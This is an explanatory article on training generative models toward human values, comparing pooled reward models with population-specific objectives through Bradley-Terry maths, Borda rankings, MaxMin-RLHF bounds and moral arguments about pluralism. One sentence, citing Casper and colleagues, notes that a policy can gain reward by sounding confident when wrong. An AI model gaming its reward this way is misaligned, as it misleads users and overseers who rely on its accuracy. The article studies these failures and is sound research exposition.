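# Population-specific objectives versus a single aggregate objective for encoding human values in generative models

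## How a generative model is trained toward human values

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Developers usually build one in two stages, first training it to imitate a very large collection of text or pictures, then adjusting it so that people find its output useful and acceptable. The second stage, called post-training, requires some measure of which outputs are better. For qualities such as helpfulness or tact, developers base that measure on human judgments.

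Standard practice is to learn an *aggregate objective* from those judgments. This is one score that combines many people's judgments and is meant to stand for everyone. The alternative is to learn a *population-specific objective* for each population whose values differ, and to train or steer the model with several of them. A population-specific objective is a score, learned or written from one population's judgments, that developers train or test a model against. A *population* is a group of people, defined by a stated criterion, whose judgments set the standard.

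*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of post-training with two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only his name and the dates of his two terms.

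Post-training now has several parts. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. People's judgments enter mainly through preference tuning, whose best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

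### From comparisons to a score

Mathematically, the model is a *policy*, π, that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. Given prompt x, the model produces output y with probability π(y|x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. It starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which developers have already tuned on good example answers. For each prompt, the policy produces two answers and a human labeller picks the better one, which is often easier than writing an expert answer.

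To turn choices into a score, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( η · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The *choice sharpness* η measures how reliably a person's choices follow their own rewards. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large η they almost always pick the answer with the higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues leave η out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The chance of preferring the first answer is then 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

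The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing, and the score has no natural zero. Choices also reveal only the product of η and the reward gap, so a person who cares a little and chooses carefully can produce the same data as a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. The sizes of scores learned from different groups' comparisons are therefore not directly comparable.

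Developers next fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. If y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected, training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's until the predicted chances match the recorded choices. If labellers pick the first of two answers 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.

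### Expected reward minus a penalty

With a score in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The objective has two terms:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the outputs of the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on. It also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

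This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). For a fixed prompt, substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

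Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often and the reward gap between them is 1. The higher-scoring answer rises to 73% of outputs with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak (low β), an error that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

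The exponential form is older than language models. It is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, and control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that human-preference training and verifiable-reward training share this objective and differ only in the source of the score r. It also notes that many practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, so a trained model may only roughly match π_opt.

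Some methods skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the rearranged formula for r into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels because only differences in r matter. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The score is still present implicitly, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so the question of whose judgments it contains remains.

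### The same scheme for images

For an image generator, x is the text prompt, y is the picture, and r(x, y) rates the picture for that prompt. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (*DPOK*, 2023) treated each step as an action and gave the reward only for the finished picture. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion using rewards from ImageReward, a reward model built from human assessments of images paired with text.

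The penalty has to be adjusted because the probability of a finished picture is a sum over all the denoising paths that could lead to it, and that sum has no closed formula. Fan and colleagues therefore penalised the total divergence across the individual denoising steps, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished pictures. In their experiments, this training generally beat supervised fine-tuning on both image quality and fit to the prompt.

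A score for images can also come from a single population. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes scorers for three disability communities, two based in Kenya and one in the United States. A designated lead in each community rated AI-generated images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for how well they matched how the community wants to appear. The researchers chose ratings over pairwise comparisons after consulting the communities. The leads found it hard to compare two images that failed in different ways, and could not consistently separate representation from image quality.

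This kind of scorer predicts the rating directly, so it does not use the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers tested the scorers for measurement and for filtering out unsuitable images, and mention reward modelling only as a further use.

### One score or several

To get a policy for population u, the only change the pipeline needs is to replace r in the objective with r_u, the score learned from that population. The resulting policy π_u(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_u(x, y)/β).

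Developers can build an aggregate objective by fitting a separate score for each population and combining the scores, for instance by summing w_u · r_u over all populations. They can also fit one *pooled reward model* to everybody's comparisons without regard to who made them, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes as the standard pipeline. In pooled data, the weight w_u is the share of comparisons that came from population u, whether or not anyone chose that share.

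Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begin their formal account of the method with one human whose desires match one reward function, and warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways. Real datasets come from many labellers. If 73% of judgements favour one response over another, the model learns the same reward gap whether each labeller would pick that response 73% of the time or 73 in 100 labellers firmly prefer it and 27 firmly prefer the other. A model trained on the pooled judgements therefore averages over the disagreement.

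| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r_u | score learned or written from the judgments of population u |
| w_u | group share: the weight of population u in the data or in a combined objective |
| β | strength of the KL penalty |
| η | choice sharpness in the Bradley-Terry model |

Papers use these letters differently, and confusing them can reverse a conclusion. Halpern and colleagues multiply the KL term by 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use β for choice sharpness. *GIFT* (2026) writes the KL coefficient as λ and keeps β for another quantity. The safest check is whether the letter multiplies the KL term or appears in the formula for human choice.

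### Preferences, ratings and values

A *preference* ranks one output above another. A *rating* places one output on a scale, usually against a stated criterion. A *value* is a standard, such as honesty, health or beauty, that gives a person reasons for such judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Two people may both prefer a blunt answer, one because he values honesty and the other because she is in a hurry, but disagree on the next prompt.

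Labels in RLHF are narrower still. Labellers typically judge whether an output is helpful or harmless, which need not express what they would want all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Their answer doesn't show whether they think, on legal and moral grounds, that the model should generate them.

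Preferences and ratings can also conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite long-standing psychological evidence that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher. Some responses may not reflect any opinion, because the task requires an answer even from people who have none. Using two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this change could come from a different mix of annotators, if inconsistency is more common in some groups than in others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments of clear quality differences rest on stable preferences, but they have doubts about judgments on contested and value-laden questions, where separate objectives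 would matter most.

The wording of a question can create an apparent difference between populations. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If two populations read the word differently, the remedy is a clearer question, because fitting a separate score to each population would preserve the misunderstanding. The interface also affects feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects how researchers collect it as well as what people prefer.

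*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers substitute preferences for values, which is sound only if certain assumptions from economics hold. Casper and colleagues warn that, in practice, a policy can gain reward by sounding confident when it is wrong, because the reward model learns what people approve of. A learned score is thus a record of preferences or ratings, and how well it serves as evidence of values depends on how researchers obtained it. This is true of both r_u and a pooled score.

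### Three things a model can do about disagreement

An accurate record of a disagreement does not settle how the model should behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possibilities, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

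- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of reasonable views. The model sets out all three positions. Someone must decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision can give a fringe view false balance.
- **Steerable pluralism** means following a stated perspective. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model answers consistently from that priority. A policy that receives such a signal is a *conditional policy*. A broad label such as a nationality can lead it to stereotype the people it is meant to represent.
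- **Distributional pluralism** means reproducing the population's frequencies. Over many runs the model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. This suits simulated surveys, but it requires a choice of reference population, and it repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

Each aim needs its own test. A model can list every position and still misjudge how common each one is.

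Maximising a score does not in general achieve the distributional aim, even when the score is correct. Suppose the residents' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options, with η = 1. Suppose also that the reference policy produces the three positions equally often. The exact solution then matches the residents' shares at β = 1, but the most popular position makes up about 66% of answers at β = 0.5 and more than 99% at β = 0.1. Sorensen and colleagues report initial evidence, from their own experiments and other work, that standard alignment procedures may reduce distributional pluralism in language models.

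## What happens when groups that disagree are pooled

In a hypothetical dataset, two groups compare outputs A and B for the same prompt. Group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons and picks A with probability 0.9. Group 2 supplies the other 20% and picks A with probability 0.1. With η set to 1, the reward gap between A and B under the Bradley-Terry model is log(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 for group 1 and −2.20 for group 2.

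In the pooled data, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so a reward model trained on them learns a gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. This is less than half of group 1's gap and has the wrong sign for group 2.

Policy training then acts on the gap. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the exact solution gives these results:

| Score used in training | Reward gap, A minus B | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.25 |
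|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's | +2.20 | 90% | 99.98% |
| Group 2's | −2.20 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Pooled | +1.05 | 74% | 98.5% |

The reward model captures the 74–26 split in the pooled data, and at β = 1 the pooled policy reproduces it, so group 2's favourite makes up 26% of outputs. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 reduces that share to 1.5%, and nearly all outputs are then the majority's choice.

Some developers discard the disagreement even earlier. Halpern and colleagues note that in many prominent deployments, developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's label before fitting. A then beats B in 100% of the training data, which no longer includes group 2's judgments.

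Casper and colleagues call fitting one reward to a diverse group of people "a fundamentally misspecified problem", and conclude that the majority wins when preferences differ. But a minority can also win if it chooses more consistently, because the reward is fitted to individual choices. Suppose 60% of comparisons come from a group that picks A over B with probability 0.6, and the other 40% come from a group that picks B with probability 0.9. The pooled probability of picking A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, so B gets the higher score even though the larger group prefers A.

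### Why the fit recovers an average

Let p_u be the probability that group u prefers A, and let q be the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected training loss is

Σ_u w_u · [ −p_u log q − (1 − p_u) log(1 − q) ]

The prediction q is the same for every group, because the model's input does not identify who made a comparison. The sum therefore simplifies to −p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q), where p̄ = Σ_u w_u p_u is the share-weighted average. Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p̄)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p̄. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an implicit averaging over groups.

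The fit averages probabilities rather than rewards, so the pooled reward gap is 1.05, while the share-weighted average of the two groups' gaps is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32. The strength of a group's preference also has little effect on the pooled gap. If group 2's gap doubled from −2.20 to about −4.40, its members would pick A about 1% of the time instead of 10%, but the pooled gap would fall only from 1.05 to 0.96.

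For each prompt, w_u is the group's share of the comparisons on that prompt, so a group that labels mostly medical prompts has more influence on those prompts than its share of the whole dataset suggests. Recruitment sets these shares. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 report that roughly half of its labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

### Three or more outputs: the Borda score

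With more than two outputs, a pooled model usually cannot match every average probability. For example, each group might like a third output, C, almost as much as its favourite, so that group 1 picks A over C 60% of the time and group 2 picks B over C equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that each group picks C over its least favourite output six times in seven. The average probabilities across the two groups are 0.740 for A over B, 0.509 for A over C, and 0.766 for C over B.

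No set of three scores reproduces all of these. The last two require gaps of 0.03 between A and C and 1.18 between C and B, which add up to more than the 1.05 gap that the first requires between A and B. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, and they rank outputs by their *Borda score*, named after the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An output's Borda score is the probability that it beats an output drawn at random from the comparison set, counting a comparison with itself as a tie.

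The proof is short. Assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and let each output have its own freely adjustable score. Write P(y ≻ z) for the pooled probability that y beats z. The loss is the sum of −P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over the other outputs z. At the minimum this is zero, so

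Σ_z P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Including z = y adds ½ to both sides. The left side becomes the number of outputs times the Borda score of y. The right side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every output and always increases with t, so an output has a higher Borda score exactly when it has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*, adding a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that the loss has a minimum.

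In the example, C scores 0.586, A scores 0.583 and B scores 0.331. C comes first even though slightly more than half of the direct comparisons favour A over C. At β = 0.25, starting from an even reference policy, the trained policy produces C 51% of the time, A 48% and B less than 1%.

### What a Borda ranking favours

C wins because both groups rank it near the top. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

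Developers often want broadly acceptable answers. If one answer has to serve everybody and a tolerable middle option exists, pooling can find it without anyone defining the groups. Group 2 is much better off in the three-output example than in the two-output one, where it got A 98.5% of the time at the same β. This benefit depends on C being among the outputs that people compared, and a question with only two possible answers has no middle option.

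Pooling can also be justified statistically. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Ordinary labelling noise can meet these conditions. A single objective can then rank outputs by average utility using all of the data, whereas separate objectives would each be fitted to a fraction of it.

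The condition fails when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of value when the grant is mentioned, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of choices favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. They note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can also protect users, since catering to the most extreme users could be dangerous.

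Pooled training inherits two further weaknesses of Borda's rule. First, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 1 answered the comparisons between B and C at random, C's score would drop from 0.586 to 0.490 and A would win, although nobody had changed an answer about A. Second, the ranking depends on which outputs are in the comparison set. Adding two paraphrases of C gives A a score of 0.553 and C a score of 0.551, putting A ahead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

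### How a pooled model can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each output's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers one output to another, the fitted reward is higher for the preferred output. Practical reward models instead compute every score from features of the text with one shared set of parameters, so changing one output's score changes others too.

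*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee then no longer holds for linear rewards, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, and it applies even when the learner sees every rater's complete ranking.

A version of their construction uses six outputs with two features each. D is at (2, 1), E at (1, 1) and F at (0, 0). Each has a near-copy, with D′ at (1.9, 1), E′ at (0.9, 1) and F′ at (−0.1, 0.05). 80% of the raters weight the features by (1, 3) and rank the outputs D, D′, E, E′, F′, F. The other 20% weight them by (−1, 0) and rank the outputs F′, F, E′, E, D′, D. The two groups disagree about every pair except F′ and F, where both prefer F′.

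The pooled Bradley-Terry fit has weights close to (1, 0), which give D, E and F scores of about 2, 1 and 0. These scores suit the many comparisons between the widely separated outputs. But the same weights give F′ a score of about −0.1, below F, so the model reverses the one preference all raters share. The published proof gives the majority the weights (1, 1), under which they would prefer F to F′. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the theorem.

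Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters contradict each other, any large reward gap raises the loss sharply because it badly mispredicts the dissenters. The weights therefore have to stay small, and the loss is lowest when they fit the comparisons that are numerous or that involve very different outputs. F and F′ are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

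More flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model satisfies unanimity when the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and all span the same distance. Even then, it can contradict a consistent majority.

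These theorems show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Complete agreement among many raters is rare, and developers often train the features along with the final weights. The result still matters for diagnosing errors, because a pooled model can be wrong about something the groups agree on. Choosing better comparisons may fix such an error without separate objectives.

### The impossibility theorem in MaxMin-RLHF

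Chakraborty and colleagues tried to measure how far a pooled objective must fall short for a particular group. They assume a linear reward with weights φ and measure disagreement by *total variation distance*. For a single pair, this is the difference between two groups' probabilities of choosing A, which in the 80/20 example is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Their Lemma 1 bounds the difference between the pooled weights and group u's own weights:

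‖φ_pooled − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − w_u) / (4D)

D is an upper limit on the length of any output's feature vector. ε is the distance from u to some other group j, minus the largest distance from j to any group except u. The lemma applies when ε is positive. With only two groups, nothing is subtracted, so ε is 0.8. For group 2, ε(1 − w_u) is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals the difference between the pooled probability of 0.74 and the group's own 0.10. For group 1, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The guaranteed mismatch is therefore largest for distinctive groups with small shares.

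The bound is loose. If A and B differ in one feature, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B, the lower bound on group 2's mismatch is 0.16, but the actual mismatch is about 3.24, the sum of two terms that round to 1.05 and 2.20.

Theorem 1 carries the mismatch over to the policy. The *alignment gap* of group u is the amount its own KL-penalised objective loses when it gets the pooled policy instead of the policy trained on its own reward. The theorem states:

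gap_u ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε(1 − w_u) / D²

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and L limits how sharply log-probabilities can change.

This bound does not follow from the proof. The proof first bounds the gap below by λ/(4β²L) times the *square* of the reward mismatch. Squaring Lemma 1 gives ε²(1 − w_u)²/(16D²), but the proof's final line has ε(1 − w_u)/(16D²). Because ε(1 − w_u) is at most 1, leaving out the square on this factor overstates the guaranteed gap. The factor should be 0.41 instead of 0.64 for group 2, and 0.026 instead of 0.16 for group 1.

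The printed bound is false for groups that barely disagree. Suppose two equal groups choose A with probabilities 0.5025 and 0.4975, with the same single feature, an even reference policy and β = 1. The first group's true gap, β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own, is about 0.0000125, which is below the theorem's lower bound of 0.0000194. The proof also drops the normalising constants Z(x) when it replaces policies with rewards, so restoring the square would not be enough to complete it.

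The qualitative conclusion still holds. A group loses something if its own best policy differs from the pooled one, and in the 80/20 example the minority loses more. "Impossibility" refers to this shortfall from each group's own ideal, and does not mean that no single model can satisfy several groups. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a single policy as the remedy, chosen so that the worst-served group does as well as possible.

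Their small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, illustrates the difference. In 80% of the preference data the better film review was the more positive one, and in 20% it was the shorter one. Ordinary pooled training produced positive but long-winded reviews. The alternative policy produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the two preferences were compatible and pooled training had not satisfied one of them.

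### Evidence from simulated and real raters

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the size of the minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, on both groups' preferences. The first three accuracy columns below are their results. The last is calculated from those results by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

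| Majority : minority in training | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Equal-weight average | Average weighted by training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42 at 10:1, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most of the drop occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. A developer could easily miss it because, on test data with the same mix as the training data, overall accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1 (last column).

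The trained policies followed the same pattern. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy trained on the 10:1 data to the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, so training made the model worse by the minority's standard. However, the test used only 50 prompts, and simulated annotators given opposite one-sentence instructions have more clear-cut disagreements than people do.

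Data from human raters also show pooling effects, though less directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The two groups of raters answered different questions, so the result shows the effect of mixing standards but isn't evidence that the raters held different values.

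More recently, Nasipuri and colleagues used a dataset called Machine Deliberation, which records each annotator's labels separately, to count how often a linear reward model contradicted a unanimous or majority preference. Their own fitting method, which penalises such contradictions, produced 16.12% fewer of them in total than the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Some of the ordinary model's conflicts with its raters were therefore avoidable with the same features. This relative figure does not show how common the conflicts are, and it does not break them down by group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed many majority verdicts, so part of what looks like disagreement between groups may be unreliable answering.

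### Checking a pooled model group by group

When a dataset does not identify its raters, a developer can still look for signs of hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. They compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the outputs themselves explain. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer with only one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly and strongly split.

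In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe another approach, which is to learn a collection of reward functions whose votes match the annotators'. In the 80/20 example, 74% of the functions would rank A above B. This preserves the disagreement but does not recover the two groups or show who belongs to the 26%.

Group labels allow a more direct test. The developer sets aside some comparisons from each group, including some from raters whose answers the model has never seen, and measures the pooled model's accuracy on each group separately. In the 80/20 example, the pooled model always predicts A, so it is right 90% of the time for group 1, 10% for group 2, and 74% overall. The overall figure would not look suspicious, because it falls within the 63% to 77% range of agreement rates that Casper and colleagues list for well-known feedback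 studies from 2020 to 2022.

A group can score low without having different values, because its members may answer less consistently or may have labelled harder prompts. The developer should compare groups on the same prompts and train a separate model on each group's comparisons. In the example, a model trained only on group 2 would reach 90%, so pooling accounts for the 80-point difference. If a group's own model did no better than the pooled one, there would be little reason to keep a separate objective, unless the group had supplied too few comparisons to train on.

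Accuracy depends only on which output the model ranks higher, so the test should also include the predicted probabilities. The pooled model is as accurate for group 1 as group 1's own model, yet it predicts that the group chooses A 74% of the time, when the actual rate is 90%. The average loss, −log of the probability given to the actual choice, reflects this difference. Under the pooled model it is 0.41 for group 1 and 1.24 for group 2, compared with 0.33 for each group under its own model.

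Differences between groups can appear by chance in small samples. With 400 independent comparisons, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the error is larger if a few raters supplied most of the answers. Reassigning raters to groups at random and repeating the whole comparison shows how large a difference chance can produce. If the observed differences are no larger than that, and the pooled model does about as well for each group as that group's own model, one objective is enough for those groups on those prompts.

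## Moral arguments for and against separate objectives

Testing a pooled model group by group can show that it serves one population badly, but concluding that the developer ought to give that population its own objective also requires a moral premise.

Some disagreements between populations are matters of taste. For example, a user might ask a model how much chilli to put in a curry, when most people in one population like their food hot and most people in another like it mild.

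The other case is contested. A woman has a job offer in a distant city, but her ageing parents expect her to stay and look after them. She asks the model what to do. Most people in one population put the duty to parents first, while most in another put the career first. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, cite conflict between family and career as an example where statistical consensus can favour individual autonomy and marginalise collectivist norms.

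### Difference, correctness and deference

Arguments for separate objectives often run three claims together:

- **Descriptive:** populations differ in their values.
- **Metaethical:** no ranking of those values is the correct one. (Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true.)
- **Normative:** a model that serves a population should defer to that population's ranking.

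*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) states that the core premise of pluralistic alignment is that there is no one "correct" set of human values, and explains this by the fact that cultures and individuals hold conflicting values. That explanation supports only the descriptive claim that people's values differ.

The metaethical claim also has several versions. *Value pluralism*, associated with Isaiah Berlin, holds that there are several genuine values and that no universal hierarchy settles every conflict between them. *Relativism* holds that a moral judgment is right or wrong only by the standards of some society. *Universalism* holds that at least some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever their society accepts. A pluralist can also be a universalist who thinks, for example, that loyalty to parents and freedom to choose one's work matter everywhere, but that neither always outweighs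 the other.

There is good evidence that demographic groups judge model responses differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the groups compared was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

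The fact that populations disagree does not show that a model should defer to each population's values. Two populations might disagree about whether a husband may beat his wife. That disagreement would be as real as the one about the job offer, yet few people would conclude that a model should recommend beating wherever most people approve of it. The argument for deference needs a further premise that explains why deference is right about the job offer but wrong about the beating.

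That premise doesn't follow from the metaethical claim. If no ranking of values is correct, then neither is one that puts respect for other cultures above uniformity, and a developer who imposes her own values on everyone has made no moral error.

The normative claim also doesn't depend on the metaethical one. Someone who believes that the woman's question has a correct answer can still think the choice is hers, or doubt that the developer knows the answer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) adds a political reason drawn from the philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people still disagree about how to live after hearing the evidence and arguments, so a developer who builds one moral doctrine into AI imposes it on people who reject it. Gabriel also points out that developers can only align a system with beliefs about value. Such beliefs might be worth following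 because they track moral truth, or because shared beliefs help communities cooperate.

An argument for separate objectives therefore needs a premise about who is entitled to settle a given question. In the chilli case, the obvious premise is that people are entitled to decide how their own dinner tastes.

### The argument from value pluralism

1. Several genuine values conflict, and no single ranking of them is correct in every case.
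2. An aggregate objective applies one ranking to everybody.
3. A model should not apply one ranking to people who reasonably hold another.
4. Therefore, populations with different rankings should have separate objectives.

A population-specific objective still applies one ranking. Because r_u is a single number, it fixes how much of one value can make up for a loss in another. Yet the conflicts that pluralists describe also occur within a population or a person. The woman with the job offer may care deeply about both her parents and her work. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes dilemmas in which every option is ethically troubling and the wrongs have no common measure.

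A model trained on the family-first score might simply tell her to stay, which would hide the conflict as much as a pooled model telling her to go. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds that Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls share a commitment to keeping genuine value conflict visible when people deliberate. That commitment favours an answer that sets out both considerations, an approach called Overton pluralism.

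Separate scores are still useful to a developer who wants the model to present both positions fairly. The developer needs to know what each population would accept as a fair statement of its view, and a pooled score does not contain that information. Pluralism therefore supports learning separate scores more strongly than it supports answering each population using only its own score.

### The argument from standing

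1. When an image misrepresents a group, members of that group bear most of the consequences.
2. They also know best what a good depiction contains.
3. People in that position have a special claim to set the standard for their own depiction.
4. A pooled objective gives a small group almost no influence over that standard.
5. Therefore, the group should have its own objective for images of itself.

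*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* takes the view that a community should define and negotiate its representation internally. Blind people in Kenya, for example, want more than a correctly drawn braille display. They also want images of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that schooling them matters little because they have few job prospects. Outsiders rating images for realism would have no reason to reward such images.

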